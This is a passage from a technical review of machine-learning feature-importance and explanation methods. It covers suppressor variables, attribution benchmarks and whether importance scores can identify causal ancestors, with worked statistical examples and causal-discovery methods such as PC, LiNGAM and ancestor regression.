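where $r_j$ is the correlation between feature $j$ and the target, and the weights come from a single model with all the features. For standardised features and a least-squares model, the sum over all the features is R². The share of $X_2$ is zero because $r_2$ is zero.

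The result changes if the analyst refits the model for each set of features. With ordinary R² as the worth, $X_1$ alone explains 0.56 of the variance and both features together explain 0.78, so the Shapley values are 0.67 for $X_1$ and 0.11 for $X_2$. Wilming and colleagues also refit the model, but they find a negative share for $X_2$ because they scale the weights of the two-feature model to length 1.

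Martin and Haufe object that the zero holds only for this example and for a particular approximation. The approximation matters more than the example, because the formula gives each feature $w_j r_j$ in any linear model, whatever order the features are added in. An uncorrelated feature therefore always gets zero, but this is because the formula no longer measures what a feature adds to the others. A Shapley value that does measure this will credit a suppressor unless its gains cancel out. Martin and Haufe's remedy, cc-Shapley, intervenes on the other features instead of using their observed values.

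### Benchmarks with planted suppressors

In their earlier paper, Wilming and colleagues built a benchmark of 8 × 8 pixel images to measure how much credit suppressors get in larger problems, which formulas for two features do not show. A signal that depends on the class appears in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor that is independent of the class appears in the upper left and upper right, and correlated noise covers the whole image. A model can use the upper right corner to remove the distractor from the upper left, but any credit for the upper right is a false positive because that corner is unrelated to the class.

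They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained logistic regressions, which classified almost perfectly at the highest strength. One measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen signal pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen non-signal pixel, which is 0.5 for guessing.

LIME and permutation importance levelled off at a median AUROC of about 0.6, even when the model was nearly perfect. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well. Permutation importance and relevance propagation assigned more importance to the upper right corner, which has no signal, than to the lower left, which has only signal and background noise. Four methods came close to a perfect score: PatternNet, PatternAttribution, the covariance between each pixel and the model output, and FIRM, which measures how much the average output varies with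 a feature.

AUROC also penalises a method for leaving out signal pixels that the model may not need. Wilming and colleagues therefore used a second measure based only on the highest-scoring pixels. The gaps between methods shrank, but the ranking was similar. The success of covariance is not very surprising, because in these data a pixel counts as important exactly when its covariance with the class is nonzero.

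In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) moved to 64 × 64-pixel images and to tasks that a linear model cannot solve. The images contain T-shaped or L-shaped blocks on one of three kinds of background. The first is noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. The second is smooth noise, so pixels next to a shape carry information about the noise on top of it and become suppressors. The third is a photograph. Clark and colleagues tested 16 methods on three types of model, with 40,000 images per dataset. They measured how much of the importance fell on the shapes, and how far the rest would have to move to reach them.

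Explanations were usually worse on smooth backgrounds than on independent noise. When the shapes could move and rotate, a simple edge detector that ignores the model beat nearly all the methods on smooth backgrounds. Explanations also differed greatly between models with similar accuracy. *EXACT* (2024), a platform for comparing explanation methods, includes these tasks.

Clark and colleagues adjusted the signal strength to keep the models accurate, which complicates the comparison between backgrounds. For the moving shapes, the signal made up 57.5% of the mix with independent noise but only 37.5% with smooth noise, so fainter shapes may account for part of the difference. The strengths were equal in the exclusive-or task, but its standard of correctness is open to question. The class depends on whether two shapes have the same sign, so no single pixel is associated with it. The benchmark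 still counts the pixels of both shapes as important, which seems sensible but departs from the statistical association property that Wilming and Haufe defend elsewhere.

None of these benchmarks shows how common strong suppressors are in real data. Wilming and colleagues say this is hard to estimate and probably differs between fields, and they recommend simulations that resemble the data at hand.

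### Is the score true of the model?

One defence of these methods is that the model does use the suppressor. Without $X_2$, the model in Example A would make about four times as many errors. A score of zero would mislead a developer who wants to know which columns a product has to keep collecting. Wilming and colleagues accept that nonzero scores for suppressors can help with debugging.

They reply that many readers take a score as information about the target. If a method highlights a brain region in a model that predicts a neurological disease, researchers will usually discuss that region as a correlate or even a cause of the disease. Conversely, a doctor who knows that a highlighted feature has nothing to do with the disease may reject a model that uses it correctly.

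Haufe and colleagues add that the weights alone do not show how the model uses a feature. If the features in Example A had independent noise and both carried information about the target, weights of 0.70 and −0.71 would mean that the model was combining information from both. With correlated noise, the same weights mean that the model is using a feature unrelated to the target to remove noise from the other feature.

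The defence succeeds for anyone who asks only about the model. The reply depends on how people read the scores, and the evidence for that is thinner. Wilming and colleagues support it with examples from published papers, but they present their assumption about readers as a belief rather than a measured result. Still, anyone who uses scores to look for causes is asking about the target, and for that purpose crediting a suppressor is an error.

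### Scoring each feature alone

Suppressors get credit because a score considers several features together, so one remedy is to consider them one at a time. In 2014, Haufe and another group of co-authors proposed replacing the weights of a linear model with its "pattern", the covariance between each feature and the model output:

$$a_j = Cov(X_j, f(X)), \qquad \text{or in matrix form} \qquad a = \Sigma_X w,$$

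where $\Sigma_X$ is the covariance matrix of the features. In Example A this gives 0.91 and 0. The zero is no accident. For the best linear least-squares predictor, the covariance between each feature and the output equals the covariance between that feature and the target, so a feature uncorrelated with the target gets zero.

For the same reason, the pattern gives little information about the particular model. If the data contained an exact copy of $X_1$ to which the model gave no weight, the copy would also score 0.91. The pattern is therefore useful to a scientist who wants to know which measurements carry the signal, but not to an auditor who wants to know which columns the model uses.

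Scoring each feature alone also misses causes that matter only in combination, as in the exclusive-or example. In 2025, Benedict Clark and others extended the pattern idea to generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature, but Martin and Haufe include this method among those with the same limitation.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, propose a local version called PatternLocal. It first fits a linear model with weights $w$ around the case, as LIME does. It then takes real training cases, gives more weight to those near the case, and computes

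$$a_j = \frac{Cov_{near}(X_j, \tilde{y})}{Var_{near}(\tilde{y}) + \lambda}, \qquad \tilde{y} = w^\top X,$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant that stabilises the result.

Their test example combines a suppressor with an interaction. Let $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$ be independent normal variables. The features are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and the target is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. No feature is associated with the target on its own. The gradient of the best model is proportional to $(s_2, s_1, s_1 - s_2)$, so it usually credits $x_3$. Gjølbye and colleagues derive PatternLocal scores proportional to $(s_2, s_1, 0)$, which credit the two features that carry the interacting signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ and assign zero to the suppressor $x_3$.

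But the derivation assumes that the features have the same covariances near the case as in the whole dataset, which is true only if the neighbourhood is very wide. Suppose $d$ has variance 1 and the case has $s_1 = -1$ and $s_2 = 1$, where the gradient is proportional to (1, −1, −2). If the neighbourhood is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the covariances change and PatternLocal's scores are proportional to (1, −1, −1), so the suppressor gets as much credit as each of the other features. In a very small neighbourhood, the scores return to the gradient. An analyst therefore has to trade a local explanation against protection from suppressors. In Gjølbye and colleagues' simulation of this example, the average score of $x_3$ was close to zero.

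On the *XAI-TRIS* images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on the exclusive-or task and on moving shapes, except that edge detectors matched or beat it when the moving shapes were on smooth backgrounds. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings, if any, to match the known shapes in a separate set of images. PatternLocal had more settings to tune than LIME. Analysts with real data can't tune a method this way because they don't have a known answer to match.

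They also tested it on brain scans with artificial lesions, where a network had to classify the lesions' outlines as regular or irregular. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Method | Distance from lesions (0 to 1) | Importance outside lesions |
|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 96.9% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97.1% |
| Laplace edge detector | 0.131 | 95.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89.4% |

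PatternLocal barely improved on LIME and did worse than integrated gradients, which in theory credits suppressors. But when Gjølbye and colleagues counted only the regions with scores above 0.9, PatternLocal had the smallest distance. They argue that counting only these regions is more realistic because people often look only at the most important ones. PatternLocal also needs enough training cases near the one it explains, and a given pixel has to mean roughly the same thing in each of them. That is plausible for standardised brain scans but not for ordinary photographs.

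Wilming and colleagues suggest the simpler precaution of crediting a feature only if a conventional method credits it and a statistical test finds that it is associated with the target. In Example A this keeps $X_1$ and drops $X_2$, and it would also drop the unused copy of $X_1$ if the conventional method were a gradient. It still misses causes that matter only in combination, and with limited data the test can miss weak causes.

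## Credit for effects and proxies, and none for distant causes

Testing each feature for association removes suppressors from a ranking, but the ranking can still violate the ancestor criterion. It can assign importance to effects and proxies of the target, and it can assign none to causes that act on the target only through other features.

### Effects and proxies at the top of a ranking

With the earlier numbers for smoking, cancer and weight loss, smoking alone explains 10% of the variance in cancer, and weight loss alone explains 22%. Smoking is the only parent of cancer in the graph, yet it scores less than half as high as weight loss, which is an effect. Effects often score higher than causes because they carry information about everything that went into the target, including chance, while a cause carries information only about its own contribution.

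Proxies can outrank causes too. Suppose nobody recorded smoking, half the population lives in regions with high tobacco taxes, and 10% of people smoke there, compared with 30% elsewhere. Taxes causally affect cancer but explain only 0.6% of its variance. Gum chewing explains 6.3%, because it is a better indicator of who smokes. Ablation, Shapley values and MCI also rank gum first, because with only two features they always follow the order of how much variance each feature explains alone.

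An analyst can avoid crediting effects by using only features recorded before the outcome. This doesn't remove proxies, because they can also be recorded before the outcome, as gum chewing can be before a cancer diagnosis.

### The same data from different graphs

A score based on predictive value cannot fix this. Let X and Y be normal variables with variance 1, and consider three ways to generate them:

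- X causes Y, with Y = 0.6X + noise.
- Y causes X, with X = 0.6Y + noise.
- A hidden H causes both, with X = √0.6 H + noise and Y = √0.6 H + separate noise.

If the noise is normal and keeps both variances at 1, all three produce the same joint distribution, with a correlation of 0.6. The value function ν depends only on that distribution, so X explains 36% of the variance of Y in every case. The ancestor criterion requires a positive score in the first case and zero in the other two. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the three cases. Non-normal noise or additional variables can sometimes reveal the direction of an arrow, but only if the method is designed to infer it.

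The xplainfi package contains a simulated dataset with the same ambiguity. Its manual, mlr-org's *Feature Importance Methods for Global Explanations* (2026), gives the target as

$$y = 2x_1 + x_3 + \varepsilon,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.9 and all the features have variance 1. Alone, $x_2$ explains 64% of the variance of $y$, while the true cause $x_3$ explains 20%. The manual calls $x_2$ a spurious predictor with no causal effect. But the simulation draws $x_1$ and $x_2$ jointly, so the data would look the same if $x_2$ caused $x_1$. In that case $x_2$ would be an ancestor of $y$ with a total effect of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

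Randomised experiments are an exception. Raskutti and colleagues prove that a randomly assigned feature is associated with the target exactly when changing the feature changes the target's distribution. If a coin toss decides who chews gum, gum chewing cannot be an effect of cancer or share a cause with it. An ordinary bivariate score then identifies a causal effect, but it does so because of how the experimenter collected the data.

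### How a mediator takes the credit

In the chain X → Z → Y, Z is a mediator, which means it passes the effect of X on to Y. The ablation score of X is zero because X adds nothing once Z is known. The conditional permutation score of X is also zero for the best possible model, because that model does not depend on X. In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, Z is an exact copy of X, and Y is an exact copy of Z. Both X and Z would then have an ablation score of zero, because each makes the other redundant.

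The xplainfi package has a less extreme example with features called exposure, mediator, direct and noise. Exposure, direct and noise are independent, and the other equations are

$$\text{mediator} = 0.8\,\text{exposure} + 0.6\,\text{direct} + \varepsilon_m$$

$$y = 1.5\,\text{mediator} + 0.5\,\text{direct} + \varepsilon.$$

The noise terms have standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.2. Exposure has no direct effect on $y$, but raising it by 1 raises the mediator by 0.8 and $y$ by 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. The scores below are shares of the variance of $y$, assuming unlimited data and the best possible model. The noise feature gets zero in every row.

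| | Exposure | Mediator | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Direct effect | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Bivariate, MCI and UMFI | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Shapley (refitted models) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Ablation | 0 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Permutation | 0 | 1.35 | 0.14 |
| Conditional permutation | 0 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Permutation importance and its conditional version both give exposure zero, because the best model is 1.5 × mediator + 0.5 × direct, which does not use exposure. The two versions therefore do not separate total effects from direct ones. A random forest trained on limited data might use exposure a little, but only because it approximates the best model imperfectly.

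Ablation also assigns very little credit to the two parents of $y$. Exposure and direct together explain 93% of the variance without the mediator, so deleting the mediator lowers the explained variance by only 6%.

The bivariate and Shapley scores credit exposure because they include cases in which the mediator is unknown. They do well here partly because the dataset contains no effects or proxies of the target. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) works through a chain X → M → Y in which each variable after X is a slightly noisy copy of the one before. If the target is Y and the model uses only M, the conditional Shapley values for an output 0.5 above average are 0.25 each for X and M, so the distant cause gets credit. But if the target is M and the features are X and Y, the values in the paper give about 0.31 to the cause X and 0.19 to the effect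 Y.

Other ways of combining the gains can remove the credit again. MinShap, described by Raskutti and colleagues, scores a feature by the smallest gain it brings to any set of other features, instead of the average. A single zero gain therefore gives exposure a score of zero, and MinShap's scores match ablation's in this example.

Relative feature importance shuffles a feature but preserves its link to a set of other features the analyst chooses. *Relative Feature Importance* (2020) proves that this score is zero for any feature the model does not use, whichever set is chosen. The method can still reveal a feature's indirect influence through the features the model does use. If the analyst preserves the mediator's link to exposure, the mediator's permutation score falls from 1.35 to 0.56, so more than half of it depends on that link. The drop would be the same if the mediator caused exposure,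 so it doesn't show which one causes the other.

Cheng and colleagues defend giving indirect causes zero credit. They argue that the direct causes already explain the target completely, and that crediting indirect causes would count some effects twice unless the analyst separated them path by path. Their rule is reasonable for someone who wants a list of direct causes, or scores that add up to a total. It does not help a government that can change tobacco taxes but cannot directly set how many people smoke.

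### When the common cause is missing

In xplainfi's confounded dataset, a variable H affects a feature, a proxy and the target:

$$x_1 = H + \varepsilon_1, \qquad \text{proxy} = H + \varepsilon_p, \qquad y = H + x_1 + \text{independent} + \varepsilon.$$

H and the feature called independent have variance 1, and each noise term has a standard deviation of 0.5. The user can hide H or include it as a feature. Under the same ideal conditions as before, the scores are:

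| | x1 | Proxy | Independent | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Bivariate | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Ablation, H hidden | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.18 | – |
| Ablation, H included | 0.05 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The proxy has no effect on $y$, but its bivariate score is three times the independent feature's, which has an effect of 1. With H hidden, ablation still gives the proxy a small score because the proxy carries some information about H that $x_1$ lacks. The best model also multiplies $x_1$ by 1.44 instead of 1, since $x_1$ partly stands in for H.

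mlr-org suggests relative feature importance, with the proxy as the chosen set, to reduce the bias in the score of $x_1$. This lowers the permutation score of $x_1$ from 0.95 to 0.34, because $x_1$ varies less among cases with the same proxy value. But the model's weight on $x_1$ is still 1.44, so the confounding remains in the model.

Including H reduces the proxy's ablation score to zero, as the ancestor criterion requires. H has the largest total effect but then scores only 0.02, because $x_1$ and the proxy together reveal most of its value.

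### What a nonzero score establishes

Ewald and colleagues work out which kind of association each score can establish and under what assumptions. Their "best possible model" minimises either squared error or cross-entropy, a loss that rewards accurate probabilities.

| Nonzero score | What it establishes | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Association with the target | The feature is independent of the others, given the target |
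| Bivariate (refitted model) | Association with the target | Best possible model |
| Conditional permutation | Association given all other features | None |
| Ablation | Association given all other features | Best possible models |
| Shapley (conditional) | Association given at least one set of features | Best possible model |

The assumption for permutation importance is demanding. In one of their counterexamples, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are identical and independent of the target, and the model predicts $x_1 - x_2$. This is always zero in unshuffled data, but shuffling $X_1$ breaks the match and raises the squared error from 1 to 3. A linear model that they fitted to simulated data also learned the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$ for two near-copies unrelated to the target, and permutation importance credited both.

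Inferring independence from a score of zero requires its own assumptions. Suppose $X_2$ determines the target's mean and $X_1$ determines only its spread. A model that minimises squared error needs only $X_2$, so every method that perturbs inputs can give $X_1$ a score of zero, although both features are parents of the target. For bivariate, ablation and conditional permutation scores, zero does imply the corresponding independence if the model is optimal under cross-entropy.

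These results mainly help someone looking for ancestors to rule features out. Under faithfulness, a feature with a bivariate score of zero from such a model is not an ancestor, but one with an ablation score of zero may still be an ancestor that acts through a mediator. No nonzero score in the table establishes ancestry, because the feature could instead be an effect of the target.

The same simulation includes a chain X3 → X4 → Y, with X5 as another parent of Y. The bivariate score and conditional Shapley values credited X3, whereas ablation and conditional permutation importance did not. Ewald and colleagues write that only X5 is associated with the target given all the other features. Strictly speaking, X4 is too, because it is a parent with its own noise. But that noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so X3 can replace X4 as a predictor with little loss, and in theory the ablation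 score of X4 is only about 1% of X5's.

### Switching one input to find the parents

Cheng and colleagues prove that the average effect of switching one binary input can identify the target's parents. This works because the target is independent of its other non-descendants once its parents are known. If the features include every parent and no descendants, an exact model's output depends only on the parents, so switching any other input doesn't change the output.

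Their theorem also states that every parent gets a nonzero score, but this needs a condition they do not list. Suppose a drug raises the chance of recovery from 20% to 40% in severe cases and lowers it from 90% to 70% in mild ones, and the two groups are equally large. The changes average to zero, so the drug gets a score of zero even though it is a parent of recovery. Faithfulness doesn't exclude this case, because the drug is still associated with recovery if doctors give it mainly to severe cases. Averaging the absolute size of the changes would solve the problem.

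If smoking is unrecorded, the tobacco tax gets a nonzero score, and Cheng and colleagues accept the tax as a substitute for the missing cause. A distant cause can therefore gain or lose credit depending on whether the data include the step in between.

They also identify a false positive that an independence test cannot catch. Suppose training and hidden talent both raise a worker's output, and output and talent both raise salary:

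$$\text{output} = \text{training} + \text{talent}, \qquad \text{salary} = \text{output} + 2\,\text{talent} + \text{noise}.$$

The best prediction from the recorded features is 3 × output − 2 × training, because among workers with the same output, those with more training have less talent. Training is an ancestor of salary, so the ancestor criterion would credit it. But its effect on salary is +1, while switching the input would lead us to infer −2.

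Cheng and colleagues tested the theorem on random graphs of 40 to 80 variables, with 10,000 cases per dataset, and reported nearly 100% consistency between true parents and credited features. When some parents were hidden and had no recorded parent or child, consistency fell to between 69% and 86%. These figures are hard to interpret because the printed formula divides the size of the union of the two sets by the number of true parents, which can never give less than 100%. They probably used the intersection, which would measure the share of true parents that were credited but would not count false positives.

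A dataset simulated from a car insurance network does show false positives. The target is the cost of a customer's own car claim, and its parents are damage, car value and theft. A logistic regression and a random forest both reached 98.6% accuracy. For the regression, the six highest-scoring columns all described damage or theft. For the forest, two columns for accident severity and one for the cost of the other car ranked fourth to sixth. Accident severity is a distant cause, and the other car's cost is a proxy. The models were equally accurate, but they had not both learned the exact probabilities the theorem requires.

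### Effects, proxies and mediators in one dataset

Vowels (2022), in *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, simulated 10,000 cases from a graph that contains all of these problems:

C → X ← A → K → Y

X → D → Y → H

X → F and D → G

The next table sorts the eight features by the strength of their correlation with Y. The total effects follow from the paper's equations.

| Feature | Role | Total effect on Y | Correlation with Y |
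|---|---|---|---|
| H | Effect | 0 | 1.00 |
| D | Parent | −1 | −0.94 |
| G | Proxy | 0 | −0.93 |
| X | Distant cause | 2 | 0.92 |
| F | Proxy | 0 | 0.91 |
| C | Distant cause | 2 | 0.76 |
| A | Distant cause | −2 | −0.60 |
| K | Parent | 2 | −0.59 |

An effect ranks first, both proxies rank in the top five, and a parent ranks last. K is negatively correlated with Y even though raising K would raise Y, because A increases K and also lowers Y through X and D more strongly than K raises it.

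Vowels then trained a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network on all eight features. In the forest, only H stood out, both in its Shapley values and in the forest's built-in importance, which measures how much each feature's splits reduce the error. In the regression and the neural network, the parents K and D also stood out. X was not important in any of the three models, despite its correlation of 0.92 and its total effect of 2.

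Including the effect H as a predictor halves the weight of each parent, changing the best prediction from 2K − D to K − D/2 + H.

Vowels next removed features one group at a time. Without H, the regression and the network credited K and D, but the forest credited C and D. Without H and D, the first two models credited X, along with the proxy G. Without G as well, they credited X and K. Getting the right answer about X thus required removing an effect, a mediator and a proxy, and an analyst would have to know the graph to choose those features deliberately.

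Vowels found the forest's behaviour hard to predict even with the graph. The forest may use C because C − D/2 predicts Y almost as well as 2K − D does and C correlates more strongly with Y than K does. Trees that choose one split at a time will therefore tend to split on C rather than K.

For exploratory research, Vowels recommends measuring the mutual information between each feature and the target, or trying to learn the causal graph. Mutual information would restore credit to X, A and C, but it would also credit F, G and H.

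### Rankings compared with causal effects

Recent studies have measured the mismatch between importance and causal effects more directly. In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) simulated data from known equations, fitted a lasso regression, and calculated how much intervening on each feature would change the model's output. They then compared the ranking of these effects with rankings by importance. For features with no causes among the other features, integrated gradients and conditional Shapley values gave rankings far from the correct order, while methods that used the causal graph came close.

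This is good evidence that standard scores undervalue upstream features, but the effects are on the model's output. A feature that the target causes could still have a large effect on that output if the model uses it.

The distinction matters more in Michiels and colleagues' test on real blood cells. A neural network predicted whether researchers had exposed each cell to interferon-β, a protein that triggers an immune response. Integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, ranked the genes at the top of an estimated regulatory network below genes one to three steps downstream. Michiels and colleagues count this as a failure to find the regulators that drive the response. But exposure causes the change in gene activity, so the responding genes are effects of the target, and the ancestor criterion would give them all zero, including the regulators.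 The test measures whether a score respects the causal order among features, not whether it gives zero to features that aren't ancestors of the target.

How a study defines the correct answer can also favour one method. *Causal SHAP* (2025) compared SHAP variants on two synthetic datasets with known graphs. One of its standards for the correct answer was SHAP itself, applied only to features that directly affect the target and that no other feature influences. That standard leaves out mediators, even those that are parents of the target.

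Ghazwani, Alghazwani and Hani (2026), in *Mechanism-informed machine learning for interpretable drug release prediction*, made a similar comparison for long-acting injections, using 3,783 measurements of how much drug a polymer had released. Their model explained 98% of the variance. Across features, SHAP importance correlated at 0.76 with ordinary correlation strength, but at only 0.02 with the estimated effect of changing each feature. These estimates rely on a causal graph the researchers drew largely from pharmaceutical knowledge, so nobody knows how accurate they are. Some of the gap is still to be expected, because the features include the amounts released after 6, 12 and 24 hours, which help predict later release but are not ingredients a manufacturer can adjust.

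## Whether causal ancestry can be learned from data

Scores based on predictive value cannot separate causes from effects and proxies. Janssen and colleagues go further and call it "an impossible goal" to credit only features with a directed path to the target. They take their reason from Grömping (2009), in *Variable Importance Assessment in Regression*. The argument compares a chain with a fork:

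X → Z → Y

X ← Z → Y

X is an ancestor of Y in the chain but only a proxy in the fork. In both graphs, X and Y are associated, and conditioning on Z makes them independent, so independence tests cannot distinguish the two graphs.

Suppose all three variables are normal with variance 1. In the chain, Z = 0.5X + noise and Y = 0.5Z + noise. In the fork, X = 0.5Z + noise and Y = 0.5Z + noise. In both, the correlation is 0.5 between X and Z, 0.5 between Z and Y, and 0.25 between X and Y. The joint distribution is therefore the same, and, as in the earlier example with two variables, any score must have the same value for X in both cases. The Shapley value of X, for example, is about 3% of the variance of Y. But raising X by 1 raises Y by 0.25 in the chain and has no effect on Y in the fork.

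Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent. The equivalence class here has a third member, X ← Z ← Y, in which neither feature is an ancestor of Y. The collider X → Z ← Y is not in the class, because it would make X and Y uncorrelated.

Observational data like these therefore cannot settle whether X is an ancestor of Y, but that does not make ancestry the wrong goal. A doctor who hopes to change Y by treating X still needs to know which graph is right, because in the fork, treating X will not change Y even if X has a positive score.

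Grömping's other papers support this narrower reading. *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (Grömping, 2007) asks whether a feature with a regression coefficient of zero should get zero importance. Grömping sees no reason for a zero if the feature acts on the target through the other features, but finds a zero "far more reasonable" if another feature causes both it and the target. *Variable importance in regression models* (Grömping, 2015) limits the objection to analysts who do not know the causal structure. Crediting X is then a precaution, which makes sense if missing a cause would be worse than following a false lead. The analyst could instead report that X may or may not be an ancestor.

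### What independence tests can settle

Many equivalence classes are less ambiguous. Take the smoking example with every variable recorded:

tobacco tax → smoking → cancer → weight loss ← dieting

earache → gum chewing ← smoking

*Learning causal graphs using variable grouping according to ancestral relationship* (Cai and Hara, 2024) describes the PC algorithm as a typical method. With unlimited data, faithfulness and no hidden common causes, the algorithm uses independence tests to find which pairs of variables have a direct link, then directs as many links as it can. Colliders make this possible. Cancer and dieting are independent until the analyst conditions on weight loss, so both arrows must point into weight loss. Likewise, the arrows from earache and smoking must point into gum chewing. The links between taxes, smoking and cancer stay undirected.

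The result is a partly directed graph that represents the whole class. A feature is a definite ancestor of the target if it is an ancestor in every graph of the class, a possible ancestor if it is one in only some graphs, and an impossible ancestor if it is one in none. *Quantifying a Causal Effect from a CPDAG with Targeted Exogenous Causal Knowledge* (Hadj Ali, Le Biannic and Wuillemin, 2024) gives a way to use the partly directed graph to determine which of these a feature is. A feature can be an ancestor only if some path leads from it to the target without going against an arrow.

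| Feature | Ancestor of cancer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco tax | Possible | Undirected path through smoking |
| Smoking | Possible | Undirected link to cancer |
| Gum chewing | Impossible | An arrow points into it from smoking |
| Earache | Impossible | Its only path runs through a collider |
| Weight loss | Impossible | An arrow points into it from cancer |
| Dieting | Impossible | Its only path runs through a collider |

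Independence tests therefore exclude gum chewing and weight loss, the proxy and the effect that outranked real causes in the earlier calculations. The tests don't confirm any cause, but adding one outside fact can. If we know that taxes affect smoking and not the reverse, smoking must affect cancer, because otherwise two arrows would meet at smoking and the tests would have revealed a collider. Taxes and smoking are then both definite ancestors of cancer. If we knew only that smoking affects cancer, taxes would still be only a possible ancestor. Hadj Ali and colleagues use such differences to rank the questions an analyst should ask an expert, and in their simulations this ranking meant that far fewer answers were needed.

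An extra column in the data can make the expert unnecessary. Suppose it records exposure to cigarette advertising, which affects smoking and is unrelated to taxes. Taxes and advertising are independent but become dependent when the analyst conditions on smoking, so both arrows point into smoking. The link between smoking and cancer must then point towards cancer. The analyst has now learned from observational data alone that all three features are definite ancestors of cancer.

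Hidden common causes weaken some of these conclusions. With only earache, gum chewing and cancer on record, earache and cancer are independent, and both are associated with gum. A search that assumes no hidden variables will draw

earache → gum chewing ← cancer

and so report that cancer makes people chew gum. Fast Causal Inference (FCI), a related algorithm that allows for hidden common causes, gives the arrowhead a weaker meaning, which is that gum chewing does not cause cancer. That is true.

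In the advertising example, smoking is still a definite ancestor of cancer even allowing for hidden common causes. If something unrecorded caused both smoking and cancer, smoking would be a collider on the path from taxes to that hidden cause, and conditioning on smoking would make taxes informative about cancer. The tests show no such association. But taxes and advertising are now only possible ancestors, because something unrecorded might explain why taxes and smoking are associated.

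### Experiments and time order

An experiment can distinguish the chain from the fork. If researchers set X at random and Y responds, X is an ancestor of Y, even if the two have hidden common causes. This inference has the error rate of an ordinary statistical test. A null result is weaker evidence, since the effect may be small, or effects along two paths may cancel out, as with the contraceptive pill and thrombosis. Janssen and colleagues add that experiments can be costly, unethical or impossible, which is why people turn to importance scores.

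Time order is easier to obtain. If X occurred before Z and Z before Y, only the chain X → Z → Y remains in the equivalence class. The dates must show when the events happened, not when they were recorded, because a tumour may affect weight long before anyone diagnoses it. Dates also cannot rule out a proxy such as gum chewing.

### Non-Gaussian noise

The distribution of the noise can reveal a causal direction that correlations cannot. Let X be −1 or 1 at random, and let Y = X + E, where E is −2 or 2 at random. Regressing Y on X leaves the residual E, which is independent of X. Regressing X on Y predicts X as Y/5, which leaves a residual of size 0.4 when Y is −3 or 3, but 1.2 when Y is −1 or 1. This residual is uncorrelated with Y but depends on it, so the analyst can infer that X causes Y. If the variables were normal, both residuals would be independent of the predictors, and the regressions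 would not reveal the direction.

LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) relies on this asymmetry. It assumes linear effects, continuous noise, no hidden common causes and at most one Gaussian noise term. The example above used coins instead of continuous noise only to keep the arithmetic short. Under these assumptions, the data determine the whole graph, including every ancestor of the target. A version called DirectLiNGAM finds the causal order by comparing the two regressions for each pair of variables. Cai and Hara cite work that extends the approach to non-linear effects, where the direction can usually be found even with Gaussian noise.

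Schultheiss and Bühlmann (2022), in *Ancestor regression in linear structural equation models*, look for ancestors without first learning the graph. They regress a non-linear function of the target, usually its cube, on the target itself and all the features:

$$Y^3 \approx \beta_Y Y + \sum_k \beta_k X_k.$$

If the model is linear and has no hidden common causes, $\beta_k = 0$ for every feature that is not an ancestor of $Y$. The coefficient depends on the part of $X_k$ that the other variables cannot predict linearly. This remainder contains only the noise of $X_k$ and its children. If $X_k$ is not an ancestor, none of that noise reaches $Y$, so the remainder is independent of $Y$ and $Y^3$.

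In the coin example, $Y^3$ equals $7Y + 6X$, and the nonzero coefficient on X shows that it is an ancestor of Y. Testing the opposite direction gives Y a coefficient of zero, because $X^3 = X$. If E were −1 or 1 instead, $Y^3$ would equal $4Y$ and the method would miss X, although the direction could still be found from the residuals. Schultheiss and Bühlmann know of only two situations in which an ancestor's coefficient is zero whatever function the analyst chooses: when a cause's contribution matches the noise in this way, and when the noise is Gaussian in both the ancestor and every child through which it acts on the target.

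The method then produces no finding rather than an unreliable one. An analyst who tests at the 5% level will name any false ancestor at most 5% of the time, at least in large samples. Schultheiss and Bühlmann compared the method with LiNGAM on 1,000 simulated systems of six variables, with 100 to 1,000,000 cases each. When one noise term was Gaussian, ancestor regression stayed within the 5% limit and found nearly all the ancestors given enough data, while LiNGAM needed much less data to find them. When two directly linked variables had Gaussian noise, LiNGAM produced a false claim in about 40% of the systems, however large the sample. Ancestor regression still controlled its error rate, but it could not detect about 14% of the ancestral relations. *Ancestor regression in structural vector autoregressive models* (2024) extends the test to time series.

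The guarantee depends on having no hidden common causes, and the blood-relation dataset has one. With unlimited data, regressing $y^3$ on y and the four features gives

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The effect x4 gets zero, as the ancestor criterion requires, although it has the strongest association with y. But x3 − x2 equals the hidden cause, so the method would wrongly name x2 and x3 as ancestors. Their coefficients are so small that a test would need tens of thousands of observations to detect them. With the original 1,000, the method would usually name no ancestors, which happens to be correct.

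### Data from several environments

Invariant methods compare data collected under different conditions, or environments, such as hospitals or years. Suppose a national reform changes tobacco taxes in some regions, and a health agency has data from before and after. The overall cancer rate changes with the reform. Among people who face the same tax it does not, and neither does it among smokers alone or non-smokers alone. A set of features $S$ is invariant if the environment $E$ gives no further information about the target once $S$ is known:

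$$Y \perp\!\!\!\perp E \mid S.$$

Taxes and smoking each form an invariant set. Weight loss does not, because people with the same weight loss still have different cancer risks before and after the reform.

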